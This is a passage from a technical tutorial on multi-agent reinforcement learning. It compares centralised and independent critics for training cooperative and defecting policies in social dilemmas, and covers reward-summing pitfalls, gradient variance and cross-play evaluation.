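The effect of this limit on the critic depends on the scale of the rewards. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and unscaled returns, an estimate can move by only about 0.2 per batch, so it would take about 150 batches to rise from 0 to 30, the value of permanent mutual cooperation. Yu and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on returns standardised with a running mean and standard deviation. They found that this never hurt and often helped considerably. One can also leave out value clipping, as Amato notes.

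Yu and colleagues also recommend large batches, no more than 10 training passes over each batch in difficult games, and an $\epsilon$ below 0.2. They tested these settings only in cooperative games, so the settings are a starting point for training a defector. Of the three methods, MAPPO was the most popular when Amato surveyed the field in late 2024. COMA and MADDPG had been influential but were no longer widely used.

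### One value for each agent

Yu and colleagues designed MAPPO for agents that share a reward, as in COMA. When rewards differ, the critic must estimate a separate value for each agent. One can train separate critics, give one network an output for each agent, or add the agent's identity to the input of a single-output network.

Two selfish agents need separate values too, even though the same formula defines their rewards. Bettini's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PPO) with TorchRL Tutorial* notes that a shared centralised critic returns the same value for every agent. If one player defects on the other, such a critic can't predict 5 for one and -1 for the other, so it learns the average, 2. The tutorial advises against sharing a critic between agents with different reward functions, but this doesn't mean that two selfish agents can safely share one.

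If two agents that are meant to be selfish share a critic with a single output, the effect depends on the method. In COMA and MADDPG, the actor learns only from the critic's values. The shared critic would learn the agents' average payoff, which is 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for a mixed outcome and 1 for mutual defection. These values are exactly half the common reward, so both agents would learn to cooperate.

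In MAPPO, the agent's own reward also enters the temporal-difference error directly, so the damage is smaller and appears mainly in long games. If the shared critic is accurate, generalised advantage estimation splits the weight on a reward $l$ steps ahead, with a fraction $\lambda^l$ on the agent's own reward and $1-\lambda^l$ on the group average. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the two fractions are about equal 14 steps ahead. A defector trained this way in an apple-harvesting game would have some incentive to leave apples for others.

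PPO implementations often standardise the advantages in each batch, but when agents have different rewards, each agent's advantages should be standardised separately. Suppose one agent's advantages are 1 and -1 and another's are 10 and -10. Pooling them gives a standard deviation of about 7.1, which shrinks the first agent's advantages to 0.14 and -0.14. Standardising separately gives both agents 1 and -1. Bettini's tutorial turns off the built-in normalisation to avoid pooling advantages across agents.

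A critic shared across several orientations also needs every agent's orientation weight as an input. Without the weights, it would average the returns of cooperators and defectors, which is why the two runs normally need separate critics. It needs the partner's weight as well as the agent's own because an agent's future rewards depend on both orientations.

Returns are linear in rewards, so the critic can learn a value for each player's raw reward, and we can combine these values afterwards. With two players, the value for agent $i$ with weight $w$ on the other player's reward is $V_i + wV_j$, and the same formula works for advantages. This is convenient for comparing many weights, but separate critics are simpler and less error-prone for a single cooperator and a single defector.

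### The summed-reward error

The most serious mistake is to run a cooperative implementation without checking what it does to the rewards. *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a post about the EPyMARL library, explains that games return one reward per agent and that the library adds them together. Summing rewards is reasonable for a team, and Yu and colleagues also did it in their football experiments, but in a social dilemma it replaces every agent's own reward with the common reward.

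In the running example, the agent meant to defect therefore learns to cooperate. Someone who trained an independent defector in another library might then conclude that MAPPO's centralised critic caused the cooperation, when the reward did.

The newer version of EPyMARL supports individual rewards but sums them by default. According to *EPyMARL 2.0*, users must set `common_reward` to `False` to keep them separate. The library can then train MAPPO, IPPO and several other algorithms on individual rewards, but its version of COMA accepts only a common reward. Changing `reward_scalarisation` from "sum" to "mean" still gives every agent the same reward.

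Summing also cancels any orientation weight applied earlier. For two agents with the same weight, the total is

$$(r_1 + w r_2) + (r_2 + w r_1) = (1+w)(r_1 + r_2)$$

Every weight above -1 therefore favours the same cooperative behaviour, and only the size of the reward changes. If agents trained with different weights are all equally cooperative, even at a weight of 0, this error is a likely explanation.

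A quick check is to make one player defect while the other cooperates and print the rewards that reach the learner. For selfish agents, they should be 5 and -1. If both are 4, the library has summed the rewards, and if both are 2, it has averaged them.

MAPPO trains defectors when agents have individual rewards. *MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used it in a public goods game in which 40,000 agents on a grid each belong to five overlapping groups. A cooperator pays 1 into each group's pool. The game multiplies the pool by $r$ and divides it equally among the group's five members. Cooperating therefore changes an agent's own payoff by $5(r/5 - 1) = r - 5$. Consistent with these incentives, all 50 runs at each setting ended in full defection when $r$ was below 5 and in full cooperation when it was above 5.

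Yang and colleagues then added a reward for the number of cooperators in an agent's neighbourhood, counting the agent itself. At the strength they chose, an agent gained an extra 0.75 from its own cooperation, which should lower the threshold to 4.25. The observed threshold was 4.4. Agents trained with the same type of critic defected or cooperated depending on the reward.

Their tests suggest that the entropy bonus is another risk for defectors. With a coefficient above 0.01, some agents cooperated even when $r$ was below 5. Yang and colleagues attribute this to exploration, but a strong bonus also rewards randomness itself. A reference defector should therefore finish training with a weak entropy bonus.

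*SocialJax* changes only the reward between its IPPO runs, which isolates the reward's effect. Measuring the critic's effect requires comparing IPPO and MAPPO under the same reward.

### Choosing the critic's inputs

The simplest centralised input joins all the agents' observations, so its size grows in proportion to the number of agents. The number of joint actions grows much faster, but the input can still become too large. Yu and colleagues found that this input worked badly in StarCraft, particularly with many agents. The game's summary of the global state worked better, but it left out details about individual agents that the critic needed on harder maps. Adding the evaluated agent's own observation to the summary worked well, and removing duplicated features helped further on a few maps.

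Separate critics multiply the computation, because each of the $N$ critics has an input that grows with $N$. A single network with one output per agent processes the input only once. For large groups, Lowe and colleagues instead suggest including only an agent's neighbours in its critic's input. In Yang and colleagues' game, the critic received all 40,000 grid cells, while each actor received just three numbers: its current strategy, the number of cooperators in its neighbourhood and the overall cooperation rate.

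Amato warns that a critic given only the true state will be wrong, sometimes badly, when the agents see only part of that state. In one standard example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and agents can listen for noisy clues before opening one. The state is the tiger's location, which listening doesn't change. A critic that receives only the state therefore assigns no benefit to listening, and the agents learn to open a door without listening first.

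The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one state, so a state-only critic would give the same value after a defection as after mutual cooperation, even against tit-for-tat. The critic's input should contain at least whatever the actors remember.

Adding the state to the agents' histories is safe, because averaging over the possible states recovers the correct value for the histories:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{s|\mathbf{h}}\left[Q(\mathbf{h},s,\mathbf{a})\right]$$

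Amato reports that critics with both inputs often perform best. State-only critics can still do well in games where agents see nearly everything, which may explain their success in StarCraft.

### When the other agents' data are unavailable

A researcher who trains every agent in a simulator can usually record all their observations, actions and rewards. This access is normal for baseline policies but unrealistic for agents that learn during deployment alongside other people's systems.

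Lowe and colleagues remove the need to know the other agents' policies by having each agent learn a model of them. In their speaker-listener task, agents with these models succeeded as often as agents with access to the true policies, even though the speaker's model of the listener was quite inaccurate. However, training the models still requires the other agents' observations and actions.

A defector's critic learns only from the defector's own reward, so the partner's rewards can stay private. Training a cooperator still requires the partner's rewards or an estimate of them.

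Independent learners can be more realistic even when all the data are available. *EU-ETS under attack* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo et al., 2026) models competing generating companies in the Italian electricity market with IPPO. A simulator could give each company's critic its rivals' observations and planned investments, but real companies rarely have that information. If a baseline defector is meant to show what such a company would learn by itself, its critic should use only the company's own data.

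## How far a centralised critic stabilises training

Many researchers adopted centralised critics expecting steadier training and more cooperative agents, but Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) note in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that hardly anyone had tested either expectation against separate critics. They did so with proofs and experiments, and Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) extended the work to critics that use the state of the game in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In theory, a centralised critic that uses the agents' histories pushes the actors in the same average direction as separate critics, but with at least as much noise. The proofs assume that the critics have finished learning, though, and a centralised critic may be easier to train, so they don't settle which kind makes training steadier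 in practice.

### The same gradient on average

Suppose both kinds of critic are exact, meaning that they give the true expected return under the agents' current policies. The centralised critic has a value $Q_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ for every combination of histories and actions. The separate critic has only agent $i$'s own history and action to go on, so its value is an average over everything else:

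$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\right]$$

The actor's update multiplies one of these values by the gradient term $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i|h_i)$. That term depends only on the agent's own history and action, so it is the same for every value in the average. It therefore makes no difference whether the averaging happens before or after the multiplication:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i|h_i)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[Q_i(h_i, a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i|h_i)\right]$$

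With a separate critic, the averaging happens while the critic learns, whereas with a centralised critic it happens in the actor, over many updates. The 2021 proof assumes that agents have a fixed-length memory. The journal version drops this assumption by weighting each history by how often and how early it occurs.

Lyu and colleagues prove the result for teams that share a reward, but the averaging step doesn't depend on that assumption. It also holds when $Q_i$ is the value of agent $i$'s own reward, provided both critics estimate the value of that same reward. The guarantee that learning ends at a local optimum doesn't hold when rewards differ, for the same reason that COMA's convergence proof fails in that case.

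So centralising the critic does not by itself turn a defector into a cooperator. Suppose both players in the running game cooperate half the time and the learner is selfish. As before, a single logit sets the learner's probability of cooperating, so the gradient term is 0.5 when it cooperates and -0.5 when it defects. The centralised critic has four equally likely values, and the expected gradient is

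$$\frac{3(0.5) - 1(0.5) + 5(-0.5) + 1(-0.5)}{4} = -0.5$$

The separate critic values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 3, which gives

$$\frac{1(0.5) + 3(-0.5)}{2} = -0.5$$

When the orientation weight is 0, the learner moves towards defection, and the expected gradient is the same with either critic. Raising the weight to 0.75 makes the expected gradient +0.25 with either critic, so the learner moves towards cooperation.

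### Why knowing the best outcome doesn't help

The Climb Game shows that the same limit applies even when agents have no conflict of interest. Two agents each pick one of three actions and share the payoff:

| | Agent 2 picks 1 | Agent 2 picks 2 | Agent 2 picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks 1 | 11 | -30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks 2 | -30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, agent 1's three actions are worth -6.3, -7.7 and 3.7 on average, and agent 2's are worth -6.3, -5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore drift towards action 3. Action 1, the best action, has a low average value because it pays off only if the partner also chooses it. Agent 1 does best with action 1 only when the partner picks action 1 more than about 65% of the time, assuming the partner splits its remaining choices evenly between the other two actions.

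A centralised critic quickly learns that the first cell, where both agents choose action 1, is worth 11. But the actor uses that value only as often as its partner picks action 1, so on average the update is the same as with a separate critic. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, with 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic settled on action 3 and a payoff of 5. A joint learner, which chooses both agents' actions together, found the payoff of 11. Researchers call the inferior outcome, here the payoff of 5, a shadowed equilibrium.

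The same thing happened in Move Box, where two agents must push a heavy box together. They earn 100 for delivering it to a distant target and 10 for delivering it to a near one. Agents with centralised and separate history-based critics all settled for 10.

### How much noise each critic leaves

The average gradient is the same, but individual updates can differ a lot. The table shows the selfish learner's update in the running game, before scaling by the learning rate, when both players cooperate half the time. The column headings list the learner's move first.

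| Quantity that multiplies the gradient term | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact centralised action value | 1.5 | -0.5 | -2.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 2.0 |
| Exact separate action value | 0.5 | 0.5 | -1.5 | -1.5 | -0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sampled payoff minus the average value | 0.5 | -1.5 | -1.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 1.0 |
| Exact separate action value minus the average value | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0 |
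| Exact centralised action value minus a counterfactual variance baseline | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0 |

The learner has to average over 8 rounds with the centralised action value before the signal is as large as the noise, compared with 4 for the separate one.

The noise has two causes. The first is the partner's choice, which changes the learner's payoff by 4 whatever the learner does. The separate critic removes this noise by averaging over the partner's actions. The second is that the learner's payoff averages 2, so even a typical result pushes the policy towards whichever action it just took. Subtracting the average removes this noise. Either remedy alone leaves a variance of 1.0, and the two together leave none.

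COMA's counterfactual baseline deals with both causes because it compares the learner's two actions while holding the partner's action fixed. Subtracting this baseline removes the noise. The centralised critic makes the subtraction possible, but without the baseline it is the noisiest option in the table.

The counterfactual baseline leaves exactly zero variance only because defecting gains 2 against any partner. Lyu and colleagues use a game in which two agents make breakfast together. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. Cereal is therefore better than pickles by 3 when the partner brings milk and worse by 1 when it brings vodka. Because of this dependence on the partner, the counterfactual baseline leaves a variance of 0.25 when both agents choose at random, while subtracting the average value from the exact separate action value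 still leaves none.

Lyu and colleagues prove that policy updates that use an exact centralised action value have at least as much variance as those that use an exact separate value, for every parameter of the policy. Differences in what agents observe also add to the variance. In their Guess Game, each of two agents receives a random binary observation and has to name the one its partner received. The team earns 10 if both are right, -10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. No agent can do better than guess, so an exact separate critic gives every action a value of 0. A centralised critic takes both observations and both actions as input, so its value is 10, -10 or 0 depending on luck, and the resulting variance of 50 is all noise to the actors.

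The noise that centralising adds also depends on the orientation weight $w$. In the running game, the partner's choice changes the learner's training reward by $4-2w$, and without a variance baseline the centralised action value adds $(4-2w)^2/16$ to the variance. This added variance is 1.0 for a selfish learner, 0.39 at a weight of 0.75 and 0.25 under common reward. This kind of critic therefore adds more noise to the defector's actor updates than to the cooperator's.

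### Why MAPPO is a different case

The variance proof compares action values used without a variance baseline. It doesn't cover MAPPO, because MAPPO's critic estimates a state value, which the learner subtracts from the reward it received. In one round of the running game, there is nothing to observe before the players move, so MAPPO and IPPO make exactly the same update. This update is in the third row of the table and has a variance of 1.0.

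The two methods differ once other agents' observations help to predict the reward. Suppose a coin toss before each round adds 4 to the learner's payoff or subtracts 4 from it. Only the partner sees the coin, and it still cooperates half the time either way. The variance of the learner's update is then:

| Critic's output | Separate critic | Centralised critic |
|---|---|---|
| Action value, no variance baseline | 1.0 | 6.0 |
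| State value, subtracted from the sampled payoff | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Whether extra information adds noise to the actor's update depends on how the learner uses the critic. The coin adds randomness when it is part of an action value. When it is part of a baseline, it explains some of the randomness in the payoff, so subtracting the baseline makes the update steadier. MAPPO can be steadier than IPPO without contradicting the theory, as long as its critic learns to use the information well.

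### Critics that see only the state

The earlier warning about critics that take only the state as input can also be stated precisely. Lyu and colleagues do this with Dec-Tiger, the two-agent version of the tiger problem. When both agents listen, the team's reward is −2, and each agent hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time. The reward is 20 if both agents open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, and −100 if they open different doors.

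Suppose both agents listen twice and then open whichever door seems safer. Listening at the start of the game is then worth -16.175. A state-only critic values it at -18.175, because its input is the same whether an agent has just arrived or has already listened twice.

The error becomes much larger once the agents have information. After both have heard the tiger on the left twice, listening once more and then opening the right door is worth about 17.9, but the state-only critic's estimate is still -18.175. The paper gives 19.93 instead of 17.9 because it leaves out the penalty for listening.

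A state-only critic can bias the average gradient, and larger batches don't remove this bias. Lyu and colleagues prove that even in games where a state-only critic is unbiased, its updates have at least as much variance as those from a critic that uses all the histories. A critic that uses both the state and the histories is unbiased, but its updates have at least as much variance as those from a critic that uses the histories alone.

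In experiments the ranking was often different. Of the critics tried with COMA in StarCraft battles, the state-only one did best on most maps. Agents there rarely need to remember anything or know about distant units, so the bias is small, and the state is a much more compact input than a long history. In Predator and Prey, a chase task, agents did best when the critic had both the state and the history, despite the extra variance predicted by the theory.

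The bias of a state-only critic even helped in one game, Move Box, where agents escaped the shadowed equilibrium and delivered the box to the distant target. This benefit was accidental, and the same type of critic gave no comparable benefit in a recycling task that also required teamwork. A baseline policy trained on a gradient with an unknown bias would also be hard to interpret.

### Results in games with a shared reward

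Lyu and colleagues compared centralised and separate history-based critics on benchmarks including StarCraft, Predator and Prey and several grid-world tasks, with 20 runs per method. The two kinds of critic performed about equally well on most benchmarks. Where they differed, separate critics usually did better.

The largest differences came in tasks that require both agents to commit to a plan. In Dec-Tiger, agents with a centralised critic stopped listening and immediately opened an agreed door, for an average return of -15, while agents with separate critics did better. In Cleaner, two agents explore a maze and earn a reward for each new square they step on, so they should split up between its two paths. With a centralised critic, both took the longer path. In three navigation tasks, runs with separate critics reliably reached a good solution, but some runs with a centralised critic had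 trouble reaching one.

Lyu and colleagues attribute these failures to noisier updates, which make each agent a less predictable partner. Their most direct test is Capture Target, where two agents must catch a moving target at the same moment. As the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12, agents with a centralised critic fell further behind. They argue that a larger grid increases only the variance due to the partner's observations. But a larger grid also gives the centralised critic many more combinations of observations to learn, so a less accurate critic could produce the same result.

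Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) compared policies trained with these methods against a nearly optimal reference in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Four agents each inspected and repaired one component of a deteriorating system, which was small enough for a central planner to compute the reference policy. The learned policies cost on average 0.3% more than the reference when the system needed all four components to work, and 10.3% more when it needed only one.

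Redundancy makes coordination harder because the right amount of maintenance for one component depends on what happens to the others. In the most redundant system, the best method was IACC-PS, which used separate actors with a centralised critic and had a better-than-average gap of 6.3%. A centralised critic therefore doesn't necessarily hurt performance. However, the remaining gap is consistent with the Climb Game, where separate actors coordinated less well than a central controller, even with access to joint values during training.

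### MAPPO and IPPO in mixed-motive games

All of those agents shared a reward. The broadest comparison in social dilemmas comes from *SocialJax*, which gives a measure of cooperation for each of its nine games:

| Game | Measure | IPPO, individual reward | IPPO, common reward | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Coins of own colour collected | 101 | 164 | 126 |
| Harvest: Open | Apples left on the map | 0.9 | 23.7 | 18.5 |
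| Harvest: Closed | Apples left on the map | 1.7 | 17.6 | 18.6 |
| Harvest: Partnership | Apples left on the map | 1.4 | 17.8 | 15.6 |
| Clean Up | River tiles cleaned | 9 | 110 | 134 |
| Coop Mining | Gold mined | 298 | 522 | 571 |
| Mushrooms | Blue mushrooms eaten | 4.1 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens received | 0.0 | 28.4 | 20.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | "Cooperate" tokens collected | 59 | 74 | 120 |

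MAPPO scored higher than common-reward IPPO in five games and lower in four. It also trained less steadily, which *SocialJax* attributes to the difficulty of learning from every agent's observations at once.

The printed settings for Clean Up turn on shared rewards for MAPPO, which give agents an incentive to behave prosocially with any critic. The paper suggests that MAPPO's centralised value function encourages this behaviour, so the relevant comparison is with IPPO trained on a common reward. MAPPO cleaned 134 tiles and common-reward IPPO cleaned 110. Comparing MAPPO with the selfish agents, which cleaned 9, would attribute the effect of the reward to the critic. The paper prints no MAPPO settings for Coins, so the reward used there is less certain.

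Even the comparison under common reward doesn't isolate the critic's effect. In Clean Up, MAPPO used a learning rate of 0.001 and IPPO used 0.0005. MAPPO collected 100 steps from each of 4 games before every update, while IPPO collected 1,000 steps from each of 256 games. A MAPPO batch was therefore 640 times smaller and covered only a tenth of each game. Small batches and a high learning rate can make training unsteady by themselves, so these results are weak evidence about whether a centralised critic stabilises training.

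The measures also have limits. IPPO agents with an orientation weight of 0.5 cleaned 107 tiles, slightly fewer than the 110 cleaned by agents on common reward, but earned almost twice as much. Cleaning past a certain point may be wasted effort. In the Harvest games, many apples stay on the map when agents manage them well, but also when agents fail to pick them.

Changing the reward mattered more than changing the algorithm in eight of the nine games. The exception is the Arena, where the common reward raised the number of "cooperate" tokens from 59 to 74 and MAPPO raised it to 120. The increase may reflect more collecting in general as well as a stronger preference for cooperation, because the measure doesn't include "defect" tokens.

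Yang and colleagues tested more cleanly whether the critic changes what agents learn by repeating the MAPPO runs in their public goods game with independent PPO. Agents trained with independent PPO also switched from defection to cooperation at a multiplier of 5. Every agent in this game has its own reward, and the matching result is what we would expect if the two methods have equal expected gradients.

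At a multiplier of exactly 5, about 42% of MAPPO agents cooperated on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 45%, while the interval for PPO ran from 35% to 50%. These widths imply that results varied about three times as much between PPO runs. But at this multiplier an agent earns the same whether it cooperates or defects, so the payoffs favour neither action and noise has an unusually large influence. At the other multipliers, the intervals show practically no variation between runs for either algorithm. The centralised critic therefore reduced noise only in the setting where doing so mattered least for training a cooperator or a defector.

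Gao (2025), in *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design*, also found MAPPO steadier. Three agents in a city-building board game chose where to put parks, houses and shops. Their rewards combined their own resources, weighted at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with the state of the shared city. On a 4-by-4 board, MAPPO and a version of A2C with a centralised critic learned faster and more steadily than the alternatives. Independent learners tended to settle early on mediocre strategies and then get worse.

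This supports centralised critics in a game with partly conflicting interests, but Gao shows the result only as training curves. Gao trained the agents with EPyMARL, which by default adds their rewards together, and doesn't say whether the agents kept separate rewards. If they did not, the experiment compared methods for training a team with a shared reward. The later experiments on larger boards used only MAPPO, so they can't show whether its advantage persists.

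### Two sources of instability

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a centralised critic can make a value easier to learn while making its gradient harder to follow.

The running game shows the first problem. When the learner cooperates and its partner defects, the payoff is always -1, so a centralised action-value critic can learn that value from a single round. A separate critic has only one value for cooperating, which it learns from payoffs of 3 or -1, depending on whether the partner cooperates or defects. These payoffs have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4.

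The separate critic can reduce this noise by learning slowly, but then it also adjusts slowly when the partner changes. With a critic learning rate of 0.1, its estimate typically varies by about 0.46 around the true value and moves halfway to a new value in 7 updates. At 0.01, it varies by only 0.14 but needs 69 updates to do so, and the actor uses outdated values in the meantime. A centralised critic avoids this trade-off in a one-round game. In longer games, its targets also depend on what the agents will do later, so it keeps only part of this advantage.

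The second problem is noise in the actor's updates, which can remain even when the critic is accurate. An actor that uses centralised action values without a suitable variance baseline has to average out variation that a separate critic would already have averaged out. Lyu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance, because separate critics tend to have less accurate values but give the actor steadier updates. They expect the noise to grow with the number of agents and recommend starting with separate critics.

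That recommendation rests on games with shared rewards, and the evidence from mixed-motive games is too confounded to confirm or overturn it. It is still reasonable for baseline policies, because independent critics are simpler to set up, make it harder to mix up the agents' rewards, and give the same expected gradient as a centralised critic once the critics are accurate.

The earlier noise check, which compares gradients from separate batches with all policies frozen, can also distinguish these two problems if the critics first train until their values level off. If the gradients are then consistent across batches but differ from those before the freeze, outdated values were the problem, and a centralised critic may help. If they still vary between batches, the noise is in the actor's updates, and a variance baseline that accounts for the other agents' observations or actions may reduce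 it.

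## Testing whether the trained policies cooperate and defect

A suitable reward and an accurate critic make a good pair of policies likely but don't guarantee one. Training curves can't confirm that the policies are good, because they cover only the partners an agent trained with. The frozen policies need separate tests, scored on the game's raw rewards.

### Play every pairing

The first test is cross-play, in which the policies play many games in every pairing. Averaging each side's reward in each pairing gives the empirical payoff matrix, which can be checked against the five dilemma inequalities. The two policies in a pairing should come from separate training runs, because agents that learned together may rely on conventions that other agents don't share.

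Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a tournament of this kind, with 1,000 games per pairing. Their training games ended at random, but the test games had a fixed length so that payoffs were easier to compare. Let $M_i(X,Y)$ be player $i$'s average total reward when player 1 uses policy $X$ and player 2 uses policy $Y$, and let $C$ and $D$ be the trained cooperator and defector. The researchers scored each policy on three measures:

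$$\text{SelfMatch}(X) = M_1(X,X)$$

$$\text{Safety}(X) = M_1(X,D) - M_1(D,D)$$

$$\text{IncentC}(X) = M_2(X,C) - M_2(X,D)$$

Self-match is what a policy earns with a copy of itself. Safety compares what the policy earns against a defector with what another defector would have earned in its place. The incentive to cooperate is how much more the policy's partner earns by cooperating than by defecting.

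| Policy | Coins: self-match | Coins: safety | Coins: incentive | Pong: self-match | Pong: safety | Pong: incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | -58 | -41 | -1 | -18 | -14 |
| Defector | 2 | 0 | -58 | -7 | 0 | -19 |
| Tit-for-tat (amTFT) | 63 | -16 | 33 | -2 | -1 | 2.5 |

These scores are enough to recover the payoff matrix. In Coins, the self-match scores give R = 68 and P = 2. The cooperator's safety is S − P, so S = 2 − 58 = −56. Its incentive score is R − T, so T = 68 + 41 = 109. The same steps for the Pong variant give R = −1, P = −7, S = −7 − 18 = −25 and T = −1 + 14 = 13. The defector's incentive score also equals S − P, so it should match the cooperator's safety. The two agree exactly in Coins and differ by 1 in Pong, which could be rounding or chance.

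Both games satisfy all five inequalities, including $2R > T + S$ (136 > 53 in Coins and -2 > -12 in Pong). The payoffs also fit the games' scoring rules. Suppose each cooperator in Coins collects 68 coins of its own colour, and a defector takes its own 68 plus 41 of its partner's. The defector then earns 109 and the partner earns 27 − 82 = -55, which are almost exactly the recovered values.

A cooperator's safety and incentive scores are the negatives of fear and greed, respectively, so a baseline cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma should score badly on both. Better scores are desirable in an agent like amTFT, which lost only 16 against a defector in Coins and made cooperation worth 33 more to its partner than defection. In a policy meant to cooperate unconditionally, better scores suggest that it retaliates.

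Retaliation can change which game the matrix seems to describe. Suppose the "cooperator" in the repeated running game has learned tit-for-tat, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Two such agents earn 30 each, the same as unconditional cooperators. Against a permanent defector, the tit-for-tat agent earns $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$ and the defector earns $5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$. Mutual defection earns P = 10, so the matrix has a little fear and no greed, and the prisoner's dilemma looks like a Stag Hunt.

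Comparing actions instead of payoffs is a poor way to test cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a grim trigger agent, which defects permanently once its partner takes an action the cooperative policy would not have chosen. Its self-match score in Coins was 2, the same as the defector's, because it treated harmless differences in movement as defection.

### When defection mostly transfers reward

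Wang and colleagues tested their blended policies against each other in a grid of pairings. In Fruit Gathering, one agent's reward ranged from about 36 to 118 across the grid, while the pair's total ranged only from 151 to 157. Defection mostly transferred reward from one agent to the other and reduced the total only slightly. This follows from the rules, since apples grow back no matter who eats them, and when one agent is removed, its rival can take its share.

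In Apple-Pear, individual rewards ran from about 0.67 to 0.97 and the total from 1.49 to 1.74, so defection reduced the total by up to 15%. The table below compares the approximate payoffs with those of the other games, assuming the extremes lie in the corners of the grids, as the reported trends suggest. The Apple-Pear row averages the two agents' payoffs.

| Game | R | P | T | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Gain from mutual cooperation (R − P) |
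|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running game | 3 | 1 | 5 | -1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coins | 68 | 2 | 109 | -56 | 41 | 58 | 66 |
| Pong variant | -1 | -7 | 13 | -25 | 14 | 18 | 6 |
| Apple-Pear | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Fruit Gathering | 78.5 | 75.5 | 118 | 36 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 3 |

Fruit Gathering is only narrowly a prisoner's dilemma, because $2R$ is 157 and $T + S$ is 154. Two defectors earn almost as much as two cooperators, so it would be hard to distinguish the policies by their self-play scores. When a cooperator plays a defector, their scores differ by 82.

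The size of these gaps also determines how many games the test needs. If the standard deviation of an agent's reward across games were 10, the test would need about 90 games per pairing to put the gain of 3 two standard errors above zero, but only a handful to show greed and fear clearly.

### Schelling diagrams for larger groups

A two-player payoff matrix may not hold for a larger group. Altmann and colleagues had two agents play Harvest, found that T > R > P > S, and then ran their experiments with 12 agents. The two-player payoffs make a dilemma among 12 agents plausible, but testing for one directly requires varying the number of cooperators in the full group.

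Let $R_c(l)$ and $R_d(l)$ be the average rewards of cooperators and defectors in a group with $l$ cooperators. An agent with $l$ cooperating co-players gets $R_c(l+1)$ if it cooperates and $R_d(l)$ if it defects. A Schelling diagram plots these two rewards against $l$, showing fear at its left end and greed at its right.

*SocialJax* plots its diagrams with this shift by one, but its written conditions omit it and compare $R_d(i)$ with $R_c(i)$, the rewards of different agents in the same group. Suppose five agents can each contribute 1 to a pool, which the game multiplies by 6 and divides equally. Each contributor gets back 1.2 from its own contribution, so contributing is always better and there is no dilemma. Yet defectors still earn 1 more than cooperators in every mixed group, because they receive the same share without contributing.

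*SocialJax* made its diagrams using cooperators trained on common reward and defectors trained on individual reward, and averaged the results over 30 episodes. The three Harvest games had fear. An agent does better by defecting if some of the others defect, but better by cooperating if everyone else cooperates. A single defector in Harvest: Open badly hurts the whole group. Harvest: Closed takes more than one defector to do this, because a defector that has stripped one room must find the entrance to the other.

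In Clean Up, the motive to defect was greed instead. Apples start to grow only when at least three agents clean, so an agent gains nothing by defecting when all the others defect too. Once enough agents clean, a defector can spend all its time eating.

A Schelling diagram depends on the trained policies as well as the game. The *SocialJax* diagram for Coins shows fear but no greed, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's payoffs for their version show a greed of 41. Taking the partner's coin earns 1 in both versions, so a competent defector should be able to profit from a cooperator. The *SocialJax* defectors may have failed to learn this because they trained only with each other. The suite's labels also don't match its diagrams. It lists Coins as a prisoner's dilemma, though the diagram shows no greed, and Coop Mining as a Stag Hunt, though the diagram shows mainly greed, which a Stag Hunt lacks.

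If agents have different roles or payoffs, an average over the group can hide an agent that doesn't benefit from defecting. *Fairness over Equality* therefore plots a separate line for each agent.

The gaps between the lines also need a significance test. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) provides a good example with human players. The researchers counted the cooperators and defectors in every episode of Cleanup, then tested the dilemma conditions statistically. Players ate an average of 372 apples under mutual cooperation and 110 under mutual defection, with standard deviations of 35 and 29, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

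### Measure behaviour as well as return

One number isn't enough to judge whether agents cooperate. In Harvest: Open, the altruistic agents earned much less than the common-reward agents, but they left 38 apples on the map compared with 24, so they cooperated more by the behavioural measure in *SocialJax*.

Return can also mislead in the other direction, by rising without more cooperation. In the Arena, agents can earn more by meeting more often. Agents trained with reward exchange earned far more there than selfish agents but collected fewer "cooperate" tokens (50 against 59). The share of "cooperate" tokens among all tokens collected would be a better measure than the count.

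Group averages can also hide who does the work. Guo and colleagues use the effective number of cleaners, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the team's cleaning:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

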